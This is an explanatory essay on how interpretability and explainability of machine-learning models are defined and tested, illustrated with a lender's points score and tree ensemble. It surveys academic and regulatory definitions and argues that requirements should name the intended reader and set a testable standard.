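People could disagree about whether three and a half hours is reasonable. Lipton admits that the word is subjective, but thinks that human limits confine the disagreement to "several orders of magnitude". A minute and a week are only four orders of magnitude apart, which leaves an auditor a lot of room, so the lender should write down a specific limit in minutes.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The test is to describe each part in plain words. In the points score, the 15 is the penalty for debts above 40% of income, and the other numbers are as easy to describe. The ensemble's inputs pass the test, but most of its parameters fail. A single threshold, such as debt above 31% of income, makes sense by itself, but the next tree may use 33%, and nobody can say what the difference between the two stands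 for.

Even a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts the risk of flu by adding up weighted features. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, a model without those features could make the vaccine look harmful. Similarly, if the lender had fitted its points to past loans, the point for each year at an address might fall to zero once the score included the applicant's age.

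Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even with data not yet collected, which is reassuring if the model will be retrained without human supervision. Lipton notes that deep learning has no such guarantee. This sense does not apply to the points score if staff chose the points by judgement.

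If the lender's ensemble is a random forest, its training involves chance, so two runs on the same records usually produce different trees. The lender could train it ten times and count the applicants whom some versions accept and others refuse. To explain a refusal honestly to one of those applicants, the lender would have to say that it depended partly on chance in the training.

Inspecting the model cannot show whether a post-hoc explanation is useful. Lipton asks researchers to name an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. If the lender wants applicants to be able to contest refusals, it can change a fact in the file that the explanation cites, rerun the ensemble and see whether the result moves as the explanation implied. The points score needs no separate explanation method because the reasons come directly from the arithmetic.

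Without a test like that, a post-hoc explanation may only sound right. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another learns to produce explanations like those human players gave. These explanations may be plausible without describing how the first model decides. People also give misleading explanations. When officials attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", those explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

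### Why the type of model settles little

These tests are needed for every kind of model, including the logistic regressions and decision trees that many people would call interpretable by nature. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A model's inputs matter as well as its size. Linear models often match the accuracy of neural networks only if experts first process the data heavily, and the processed features may mean little to anyone else. Suppose the lender extended its points score to 400 items, including the logarithm of the applicant's average bank balance divided by its variation over ninety days. No loan officer could apply the score by hand or say what most of the items meant. If the lender set the points by logistic regression, the score would keep its algorithmic transparency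 but lose the other two kinds. A neural network that used the raw payment history would at least have inputs that people recognise.

None of this is an objection to a short score with plain inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. A lender that agrees still has to show that people can read its own model.

### What NIST means by the same words

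NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is revising, divides the subject differently. It uses "explainability" to refer to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and "interpretability" to refer to the meaning of the system's output in the context of the system's purpose. It adds that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did and what the decision means to the user.

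Most of what Lipton calls transparency falls under what NIST calls explainability. The 2022 ACM statement nearly reverses NIST's terms, because it defines interpretability as concerning a system's procedures.

The points score can be interpretable in the machine-learning sense but not in NIST's. Anyone can calculate an applicant's score of 39 and see exactly where it came from, but a loan officer still wouldn't know what it means for the loan. The score is meant to help the lender judge whether people will repay, and nobody knows how many applicants with 39 points would repay, because staff chose the points by judgement and the lender has never lent to anyone who scored below 60.

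The ensemble, by contrast, can be interpretable in NIST's sense even though the officer could not simulate it in an afternoon. Suppose it estimates that an applicant with a clean payment record has a 12% chance of defaulting, and the lender has checked such estimates against similar borrowers. The officer's screen also shows the figure for a typical borrower, 4%, and accurately explains the main reason for the difference. The officer then knows what the output means and why it is high, as NIST's sense requires.

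Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are about interpreting a system's output, which is closer to NIST's usage than to simulatability, so a provider that offered only a readable formula might not satisfy an inspector. NIST's distinction between "how" and "why" is hard to apply. For example, "We took off 15 points because your debts are above 40% of your income" seems to answer both questions. A contract that uses any of these words should say whose definition it follows, and preferably spell the definition out.

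### One decision or the whole model

A further choice is between global understanding, which covers the whole model, and local understanding, which covers one output or a small group of outputs. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, divides global understanding into holistic and modular kinds. Understanding is holistic if one person can follow the model's entire logic to every possible outcome, which is realistic only for fairly simple models. It is modular if the person understands one part, such as the weights in a linear model. Local understanding can require much less, since identifying one critical feature may be enough to explain a single output.

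The four-line table of the lender's policy gives holistic global understanding, and the refusal letter gives local understanding. Ward suggests that developers mainly need global understanding, to improve the design, and end users mainly need local understanding. That is a sensible default, but local explanations can hide a pattern. If the lender refuses fifty recent immigrants and truthfully tells each of them that a few more years at the same address would have been enough, each letter looks reasonable by itself. Someone has to read the rule or compare approval rates to see that the rule disadvantages newcomers as a group.

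Global understanding has the opposite weakness. An applicant may know that the lender withholds 20 points for a missed payment without knowing that their file wrongly records one.

Local explanations also hold only over a certain range of inputs. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that would most affect a neural network's output if they changed. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. An explanation of one refusal by the ensemble might likewise stop being true if the applicant's debt were slightly lower. The lender should check how far the explanation holds before offering it as advice on how to qualify next time.

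### Interpretation as a second explanation

Philosophers have studied explanation for much longer than computer scientists have, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use their work to argue that even the largest neural network is already explainable. One of their examples is a system, used in a hospital, that classifies breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. To explain one classification, you could list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the system picks the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction, just as the movement of a steel bearing follows from the laws of magnetism and the position of a magnet.

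On this view, that list is still an explanation even though almost nobody could understand it, because complexity makes an explanation harder to follow but doesn't disqualify it. Understanding, however, depends partly on the person. What a network's engineer understands may mean nothing to the radiologist who uses the network.

Erasmus and colleagues then define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Both may explain the same output, or the second may cover only some of the cases the first did, which makes it local relative to the first. The second may also be an approximation of the first, or an exact equivalent in a more familiar form. Exact equivalence does not guarantee understanding, just as someone who understands an English sentence may not be able to read its translation.

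Developers often approximate a network by distillation, which means recording its predictions on many inputs and training a single decision tree to imitate them. A tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be very large, and cutting it down makes it less accurate. The lender could try this with its ensemble. A tree with eight questions that agreed with the ensemble on 95% of applicants would be a readable guide to the lender's policy, but its decision would differ from the ensemble's for one applicant in twenty.

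Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model were already explainable. They also usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to clarify. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

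They seem right about usage, and the stipulated meaning would be dangerous in a legal text. If every model is explainable, the lender could meet a demand for explainability by printing out 500 trees, the kind of answer the Court of Justice has ruled out. The account is more useful as a discipline, because it requires the lender to produce both the full explanation and the readable one and show how they are related. The lender cannot use it to judge whether the readable one succeeds, and Erasmus and colleagues accept that this requires a separate theory of what makes explanations understandable.

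### The case for dropping the requirement

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black-box problem to solve. Part of the argument is that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of rules, captures what people mean by them.

People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Krishnan argues that when they demand interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and so overlook others. It would be better to state the aim and consider every way of reaching it.

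This is convincing for some aims. An employer can compare how often a hiring model selects men and women without looking inside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of such tools. The lender can likewise compare approval rates between groups if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. For an ensemble with thousands of thresholds, that comparison would probably reveal more about discrimination than any amount of reading the model.

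Like Górski, Krishnan distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. McDermid and colleagues agree that explanation methods do not supply justifying reasons. A method can show that a feature carries a large weight, but the people who built the model have to say why it should.

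Contesting a decision is a harder case for the argument. Outcome tests might show that the lender's model is accurate and treats groups equally across 10,000 applications, but the applicant who scored 39 can still ask whether the lender wrongly recorded a payment as missed. European law entitles that applicant to an account of the procedure actually applied, so here the lender must provide the reasons for its decision.

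According to Lipton, a useful account should rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and people should be able to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are false. "You missed a payment in the past two years" meets this standard, but "Our model has been shown to be fair" does not because it contains nothing about the applicant.

Krishnan could reply that the applicant really wants a justification. Beisbart and Räz think this is arguably true of the right to an explanation, but add that nobody can give the reasons for a decision without explaining to some extent how it came about. The applicant needs both an explanation and a justification. The lender must say that the missed payment lowered the score by 20 points, which is a fact about the model, and then defend the policy of counting missed payments, which no interpretability method can do for it.

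The argument is also weak for harms that nobody thought to test for. Someone has to name an outcome before it can be tested, and the pneumonia researchers thought of asthma only because they had read a rule in another model. Reading a model is an unreliable safeguard, since the same team missed the pattern for chest pain, but it can reveal problems nobody anticipated.

Beisbart and Räz suggest in reply that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. People save money partly because they do not know what they will need it for. A hospital that cannot list every way a model might fail has a similar reason to want to understand the model. If the lender knows exactly what it is worried about, the analogy is much weaker, and a direct test will often take less work.

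Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Erasmus and colleagues reply to Krishnan that having other solutions is no reason to stop defining it. Neither point changes the practical advice that the lender should state its aim first, test for it directly where it can, and require a particular kind of understanding where it can't.

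### Two proposals from 2026

Researchers are still trying to define interpretability in a way that people can use. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) want a mathematical definition based on symmetries, which are properties that a transformation leaves unchanged. They propose four symmetries and hypothesise that a model with all of them is interpretable to a given user.

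The central one, inference equivariance, formalises the idea that the user can predict the model. It requires that h(t(x)) = t(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the model, h is the user's mental picture of it, and t translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's own terms. In words, the user's prediction from the translated input must match the model's translated output.

Anyone could check this completely for the lender's points score. Missed payments have two possible values, debt has two, and years at the address has eleven (zero to nine, or at least ten), which makes 44 cases. A full check is impossible for larger models. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2 to the power of 100 possible versions, or about 10 to the power of 30. Nobody could check that many cases, but the number is far below the number of atoms in the observable universe, which Barbiero and colleagues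 say it exceeds.

The other symmetries deal with this and two further difficulties:

- Information invariance: a short summary of the input contains everything relevant to the output. The lender's score needs only to know whether debt is above 40% of income, so a checker can ignore the exact amounts.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's terms mean what the user's terms mean. If the score counts a payment one day late as "missed" and the applicant does not, the translation fails.
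- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about.

To illustrate structural invariance, they describe a model that gives a high output when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this, because each condition alone raises the output but both together lower it again. A researcher who also thinks in lines that bend can represent it. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

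The definition is strict enough to disqualify ordinary feature attribution, because attribution works with all the original inputs and does not guarantee a shorter summary that is sufficient. Barbiero and colleagues also assume that we already know what kinds of model the user can reason about, which somebody would have to find out by studying people. They leave it to other researchers to validate the four symmetries by showing that the usual standards of interpretability follow from them. For now, the proposal is more useful to the lender for identifying ways a model can fail to be interpretable than for certifying that it is interpretable.

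In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability, such as safety. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence shows that the action helps. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable.

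They also want any interpretability method meant to improve a model's behaviour to be compared fairly with simpler methods, such as rewording the instructions or training the model further. On one benchmark for steering language models, the simpler methods often did better. This is close to Krishnan's point that other means may reach the same end.

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard for research, not a definition of an interpretable model, but the lender can still use it to ask what a loan officer would do differently after seeing the explanation. If the answer is nothing, the explanation isn't helping the officer oversee the system. The standard isn't enough on its own, because a false explanation can also change what people do. Orgad and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness and understandability as separate requirements, and an explanation can meet either one without the other.

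A slightly earlier framework, from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), measures an explanation's value by how much it could improve performance on a specified decision, and separately by how much it does. Suppose loan officers judge 80 of 100 disputed refusals correctly without an explanation and 83 with one, while someone with the same knowledge who used the explanation perfectly would judge 90 correctly. The explanation could add ten correct decisions but adds only three. The lender might gain more from presenting the explanation better or training its officers than from looking for a new method. But to calculate these figures, the lender must know which refusals were wrong, and it has no repayment records for people it refused.

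### Matching the sense to the purpose

A researcher seeking scientific insight has different needs from the lender, because the researcher uses the model to learn about the world. Lipton notes that a simple regression might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but that associations need not be causal, so scientists still have to test them. Beisbart and Räz report the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that ignorance of a model's workings need not be the main obstacle to such insight. In Sullivan's example, a neural network that identifies melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of the disease if they have good evidence of how its patterns relate to real tumours. A researcher might therefore do better to spend time on that evidence than on tracing every layer of the network.

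For contested refusals, the lender's board might now replace its condition with this one: "On request, we will tell an applicant which facts led the model to refuse them. If we correct one of those facts and run the model again, the result must change as our explanation said it would, in at least 99 of every 100 cases we sample." The board would have to defend its choice of 99, but an auditor can check whether the lender has met the condition. The other purposes need their own conditions.

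| Purpose | What to require | Scope and timing | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Decomposability, and simulatability if the model is small enough | Whole model, before use | Plant an error in a copy of the model and see whether reviewers find it |
| Contesting a decision | Reasons read directly from a simulatable model, or a faithful post-hoc explanation | One decision, afterwards | Correct a disputed fact, run the model again and compare the result with the explanation |
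| Checking for discrimination | An outcome test first, then decomposability to trace the cause of any gap | Whole model, before and during use | Compare approval rates between groups, then examine the features behind any difference |
| Scientific insight | Decomposability, or a post-hoc explanation in the field's own concepts | Usually the whole model, after training | Turn the pattern into a hypothesis and test it on new data or by experiment |
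| Safety assurance: preventing accidents | Simulatability, or a system whose stages experts can check; algorithmic transparency if the model retrains itself | Whole model, before use | Have people predict its behaviour in chosen situations and compare |
| Safety assurance: investigating accidents | A faithful post-hoc explanation, with records of the inputs | One event, afterwards | Reconstruct a recorded incident and confirm the suspected cause by changing it |

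## Naming the reader and the expertise assumed

Several of these checks need people, such as reviewers who look for a planted error or staff who predict what the model will do. A statistician might take an hour to find an error that a new loan officer would never find, so a lender that chooses the participants can often determine the result. A claim of interpretability may mean little unless it specifies who is supposed to understand the model.

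### A property of the model

On the simplest view, interpretability is a property of the model itself and doesn't depend on who is reading it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, come close to this view. They define interpretability in terms of structure, as whether someone can work out what a model's parts do and roughly how its output depends on its inputs. They use "explainability" for the ability to connect the model with what scientists already know.

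Interpretability in their sense is "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Their example is Newton's law of gravity, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law is as easy to follow with G set to 1 as with the measured value, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. By the same reasoning, the lender's points score would be just as interpretable if it took off 25 points for high debt instead of 15, and a child who had never heard of a loan could still calculate it.

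This view appeals to people writing requirements because an auditor could count rules or parameters without recruiting readers. But a definition that leaves out domain knowledge still assumes a reader who knows something. To follow Newton's law, for example, a person has to know what squaring a number means. Gambhir and colleagues themselves describe interpretability as a statement about a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model, and call it a user-defined concept.

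They also compare it to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. That length depends on the programming language. Broniatowski (2021) notes in the NIST report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a description is short only relative to some existing body of knowledge, such as a programming language.

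This dependence is limited, though. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount for any object, because a programmer can always add a translator at the start. The choice of language can therefore change which of two models is shorter if they are similar in size, but not if they differ enormously. People are only analogous to programming languages, but the analogy suggests that structure alone might settle a comparison between the points score and a huge neural network, though perhaps not one between the points score and a small decision tree.

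### A relation to a particular reader

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) think the question in their title, *Interpretable to Whom?*, has to come first. They use "explanation" for what the system provides and "interpretation" for the understanding someone gains from it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person gains the information on offer and can use it. Even a very clear refusal letter has no interpretability, in this sense, for an applicant who cannot read the language.

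To identify the possible readers, they list six roles and apply them to a loan:

- creators, who build the system
- operators, the staff who deal with customers and receive the output
- executors, the senior staff who decide how the lender acts on it
- the decision-subject, who is the applicant
- data-subjects, such as past applicants whose records trained the model
- examiners, such as a regulator or ombudsman.

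These people's interests can conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that applicants will game the score.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines interpretability relative to an individual, called the "judge". A model is interpretable to the extent that the judge can understand how it decides, using only the model itself. Two judges may disagree, so Leblanc concludes that interpretability is an opinion, which one person cannot get from another.

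An auditor can check a claim of interpretability even though interpretability depends on the person. For example, officers may differ in whether they can predict the ensemble's decisions, but a test can show whether a particular officer can. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) defines interpretability by what an observer can understand, given the observer's task and background knowledge, and treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question. The lender's board still has to judge how much understanding is enough and defend that judgement.

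Tying interpretability to one person causes a more practical problem. The lender may employ 200 officers and refuse thousands of applicants a year. If it has evidence that one officer understands the model, it can infer very little about the other 199.

### A class of readers and a human limit

The lender can avoid this problem by making its claim about a class of readers with a shared level of knowledge, such as loan officers with a year's experience. It can then test a sample of them and generalize to the rest.

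Some limits apply to every class of reader. Lipton's appeal to "reasonable" time depends on this, since people differ in attention, memory and speed of calculation far less than models differ in size. If the reader who takes three and a half hours to work through the ensemble were five times as fast, the task would take 42 minutes. At that speed, an ensemble a thousand times as large would still take about 29 days without sleep.

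Negative claims about interpretability need less detail than positive ones. "Nobody can work through this model by hand" can be true without naming a reader, but "this model is interpretable" leaves open who can interpret it, because some people cannot follow even a points score.

The human limit is less firm than it looks from the arithmetic, because experts do not always read item by item. Broniatowski describes a meteorologist who examines the coefficients of a rainfall model and recognises an approaching cold front, where most people would see a list of numbers. An expert still cannot work through millions of questions in an afternoon, but may know which few are worth asking. The limit is therefore a good guide to simulatability and a weaker one to the other senses of interpretability.

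When writing a requirement, I would use the class of readers as the working answer, because it makes a test possible and still lets the lender rule out some models for all readers.

### Why detail can leave a novice with nothing

A more detailed explanation may not help a less expert reader. Broniatowski supports this view with fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people remember and reason with information.

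According to the theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact detail, such as "a 12% chance of default", while a gist keeps the meaning. The simplest gists sort things into categories, such as some risk or none, and slightly more precise ones rank them, such as from less risk to more. People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still separates their options.

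Readers form the gist of an explanation in parallel with their memory of its verbatim detail. They draw on what they already know to form the gist, rather than working it out from the detail. Adding detail to an explanation may therefore make the verbatim representation more precise without adding anything to the gist.

Broniatowski illustrates this with an invented table of programs that look for malicious accounts on a social media platform. One is right 52.4% of the time and another only 26.7%, so a novice would think the 52.4% program better. A computer scientist who knows that there are two kinds of account, in equal numbers, sees that 52.4% is hardly better than tossing a coin. The other program is wrong so consistently that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. The novice and the scientist have read the same figures, and only the scientist has learned anything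 useful from them. (The table's figures could not all occur together in a real program, but the argument does not need them to.)

Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least within their own field, because they have learned which details they can ignore. In research that Broniatowski cites, NASA engineers deciding whether to launch cargo missions thought in terms of "costly" and "costless". Physicians can treat patients well even when they get the probabilities wrong. If a patient is very sick, they may prescribe antibiotics even when a bacterial infection is very unlikely, because they think it better to be safe than sorry.

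Another example in the report is a system that puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 5% to 10% and advises against antibiotics. A full explanation would list the patient's symptoms, multiply each by its coefficient and add up the results. An interpretation, in the report's sense, would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people if used unnecessarily. A patient who received only the arithmetic could check every line and still not know what to do, because they lack the medical knowledge to understand "5% to 10%" as "hardly any chance", and the coefficients do not supply it.

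A 12% chance of default is more useful to a loan officer when shown beside the typical 4%, because the officer can see that the risk is three times the usual level.

The same reasoning counts against the idea that simple models are interpretable in themselves. Broniatowski points out that people can interpret a linear model or a short decision tree only if they know how to read one. To understand a chart from the pneumonia model, a reader needs to know the word "hematocrit" (the proportion of red cells in the blood), and only someone with medical knowledge would notice that asthma should not lower the risk of dying. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability fits all humans, but that there may be one for each intended audience, based on the skills and personality traits its members are likely to have.

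The report is a review, and much of the research it draws on concerns how people handle medical risks, stories and numbers. It is reasonable to predict that its findings also apply to explanations of models, but this still needs testing.

### Which knowledge counts

"Expert" can mean several things. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people make sense of data or decide what to do, and it separates knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may know a great deal about lending but nothing about data analysis or AI, while a data scientist who joined the lender last month may know both of those well but nothing about lending.

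Readers' expertise affects what they want from an explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts rely less on explanations of single outputs, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. They rely more on accounts of how the model works overall. People new to a domain want the system to explain the domain's concepts too. Skilled analysts have their own ways of working and want to keep control of choices such as which statistical test to use.

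This complicates Ward's suggestion that end users mainly need local understanding, because an experienced loan officer is an end user who may care more about the whole policy than about any one refusal. The survey cites only one study for the point about domain experts, so a lender should ask its own officers before designing anything around it.

Problems often start when people hand their work to others with different expertise. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. But the people who must make a decision also want to know why one variable matters more than another, what would happen if they changed it, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions, none of which the list tells them.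 The paper describes a common problem without measuring how common it is, but the lender can easily check for it by asking officers what they still want to know after seeing an explanation.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to the two usual ways of sorting readers. One is by role, as in the list from Tomsett and colleagues, and the objection is that a role mixes up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they need very different explanations. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Needs also change as people get used to a system, even if their role stays the same. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues say they debated among themselves whether the executor in a medical case is the doctor or the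 patient.

The other way is to place everyone on a scale from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues argue that such scales leave out what people learn from practice and from their own lives. The scales also leave out how knowledge carries over from one field to another. In a study they cite, medical practitioners wanted an introduction to AI, but they already knew from experience with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could suggest cases on which to test it. A person's place on a scale also does not determine their goal. Almost everyone, from developers to the people a decision affects, may want to know whether a system is biased.

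Their alternative combines three types of knowledge with three contexts. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. The contexts are machine learning, the domain of the data, and the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings. For the lender, the combinations might look like this:

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
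|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of tree ensembles | Training one with a software toolkit | Tricks picked up on earlier projects |
| Lending | Credit law and theories of default | Using the lender's application system | Having missed a payment, or having dealt with people who did |
| Milieu | Research on discrimination in housing and credit | Being used to recommendation systems and voice assistants | Having moved to a new country and started again |

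An applicant who has just arrived from abroad would be a novice on most scales of expertise, but may be the first to see what is wrong with awarding points for years at an address. The lender's data scientists could easily miss the problem. If the lender wants readers who can spot unfairness, it should look for such applicants as well as people with degrees.

Suresh and colleagues tested the framework on 58 papers and found that it could describe the readers in all of them. This shows that the vocabulary is broad enough, but not that someone's place in the table predicts what they will understand. Few lenders would have the resources to measure nine kinds of knowledge in every reader. The table is most useful for noticing a group of readers that a test has left out.

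### Studies that compare readers

*XAutoML* (2022) studied software that builds machine-learning models automatically, known as AutoML. Researchers recruited 36 domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers, and used cards to find out what information each group needed. Each card named a piece of information, such as statistics about the input data, and included a picture and a description because some participants would not know the terms. The researchers questioned participants before and after they used a new tool for inspecting such models. This helps separate what participants learned from the tool from what they already knew, which a single test afterwards cannot do.

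The tool's designers also imagined how a physician with no training in machine learning might use it to choose a model that predicts cardiovascular disease. She opens the best-performing model and sees that its second most important feature is the patient's sex. She disagrees with this, so she moves on to the next model, which relies on chest pain during exercise. That makes more sense to her and, after some more checks, she chooses it. But she has checked the models against her own beliefs, which may be mistaken here, since standard calculators of cardiovascular risk include sex.

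Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether real experts do the same. They distinguished an explanation's faithfulness from its alignment, their term for its agreement with what people already know about the subject. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a picture that highlights the diseased part of a lung agrees with medical knowledge, but it is unfaithful if the model actually used a mark in the corner of the x-ray.

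The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They classified each image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's classification. The explanation consisted of highlighted regions and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The researchers had invented the models, so they could combine sensible or irrelevant highlights with high or low scores, such as 0.95 or 0.05. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and asked whether they would recommend each one, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to numbers from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

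There were three tasks:

| Task | Who had the domain knowledge | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female monarch butterflies | Students only | The researchers taught them |
| Telling monarch from viceroy butterflies | Students and doctors | The researchers taught both groups |
| Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an x-ray | Doctors only | Medical training |

The students were the experts in one task and the doctors in another, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of being a doctor.

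Experts' trust followed alignment, and every test of this was statistically significant. Laypeople's trust tended to follow faithfulness, though not all of those results were significant. Students who had just learned to tell butterflies apart behaved much as doctors did with x-rays. An expert may therefore approve a false explanation because it is the one they would have given. An officer who has always believed that missed payments matter most might accept an explanation that cites a missed payment, even if the ensemble relied mostly on the applicant's address.

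Han and colleagues' result for laypeople doesn't show that they can detect a false explanation, because they were given a faithfulness score and instructions on how to read it. An applicant with a refusal letter has neither. For the analysis of individual differences, the study also kept only laypeople who had classified all four images wrongly. Someone who guessed would do that one time in 16, so the rule must either have removed most of the laypeople or favoured those who had the distinction backwards. Finally, the study measured trust, which people can have without understanding anything.

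In *Transparent AI* (2025), Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, call for organisations to teach all users to judge faithfulness, and cite this experiment as a reason. The experiment is better evidence that users need training than that training would remove the experts' bias. Every participant had received an introduction to the faithfulness score, and the experts still relied on alignment, so a short briefing was not enough. The butterfly tasks also suggest that teaching people a subject can produce that bias. If the lender trains its officers only in credit risk, it may make them more confident in plausible explanations, including false ones.

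A larger study gives weaker evidence that background matters. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Domnich, Veski and colleagues analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including fairness, completeness and trust. After excluding ten people who had failed several quality checks, the researchers grouped the other 196 by how they rated the explanations and asked whether the groups differed in background.

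They differed in experience of machine learning (p = 0.030) and in medical background (p = 0.016), but not significantly in age or education. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if background had no effect. Because the researchers tested six background factors, at least one was more likely to appear significant by chance. A common correction for six tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither result would pass. Domnich and colleagues suggest that domain experts want more thorough justification and that people who know machine learning are more critical. Both explanations are plausible, but the differences may be due to chance.

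Ratings are also a poor measure of understanding. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without making people significantly better at predicting the system, and another in which they improved people's predictions but not their trust. They also mention research in which doctors preferred the explanations that gave the most causes. This conflicts with the view that experts want the gist, unless doctors prefer a full account when judging an explanation but use only part of it when treating a patient. Either way, the lender should not assume that its most experienced officers want the shortest explanation.

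### When the ranking depends on the reader

Suppose the lender runs a forward-simulation test, in which people predict what each model will decide about new applications. It tests loan officers and laypeople, and these are the percentages they get right:

| Readers | Points score | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 90% | 70% |
| Laypeople | 75% | 55% |

Both groups are 20 percentage points more accurate with the points score than with the ensemble, so the lender can say that the points score is more interpretable on this test without mentioning expertise. It still has to name the reader when it claims that the score meets a fixed standard. If the board requires 80% accuracy, officers reach that level with the points score but laypeople don't.

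Now suppose the results are these:

| Readers | Points score | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 80% | 85% |
| Laypeople | 75% | 55% |

This could happen if officers have a good sense of who repays but keep forgetting the score's rule about addresses. Their sense of who repays would help them anticipate the ensemble, which learned from the lender's own borrowers. The ensemble would then be more interpretable for officers, while the points score would still be more interpretable for laypeople, so a sentence that ranks the two models without naming a reader would be neither true nor false.

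An average over everyone tested would hide the reversal, and the lender could determine which model came out ahead by choosing whom to test. If half the people tested are officers, the points score averages 77.5% and the ensemble 70%. With four officers to every layperson, both average 79%, and with a higher proportion of officers the ensemble does better.

Before announcing a reversal, the lender should also check whether it could be due to chance. If officers made 400 predictions about each model and were equally good at predicting both, a gap of five points or more would still appear about 6% of the time, assuming the predictions are independent. The laypeople's 20-point gap would be very hard to attribute to chance.

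The studies offer some support for a reversal, but mainly in what people trust. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, laypeople tended to give more weight to faithfulness and experts to familiarity, so the two groups would disagree on whether to rank a faithful explanation that surprises experts above a false one that agrees with what experts know. The ratings that Domnich and colleagues analysed only weakly support the idea that readers with different backgrounds judge explanations differently. Neither study asked people to predict a model's decisions, so neither shows whether the order of two models reverses when the measure is understanding.

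Fuzzy-trace theory gives a reason to expect that the order of models by interpretability will sometimes change with the reader, since a model may suit one group's background knowledge better than another's. Human limits make such a change less likely when one model is vastly larger and people have to work through it by hand. I expect nearly everyone would find the four-line table easier to simulate than a network with a billion parameters. For closer comparisons, the lender should name the reader unless it has tested each relevant group and found the same order.

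### Writing the reader into the requirement

A requirement should state what readers already know, what training they will get, how long they will have and what share of them must succeed. For the lender's own staff, it might say:

> After a two-hour course, at least 90% of loan officers with a year of lending experience and no statistics training will correctly predict the system's decision on at least 17 of 20 new applications, spending no more than two minutes on each.

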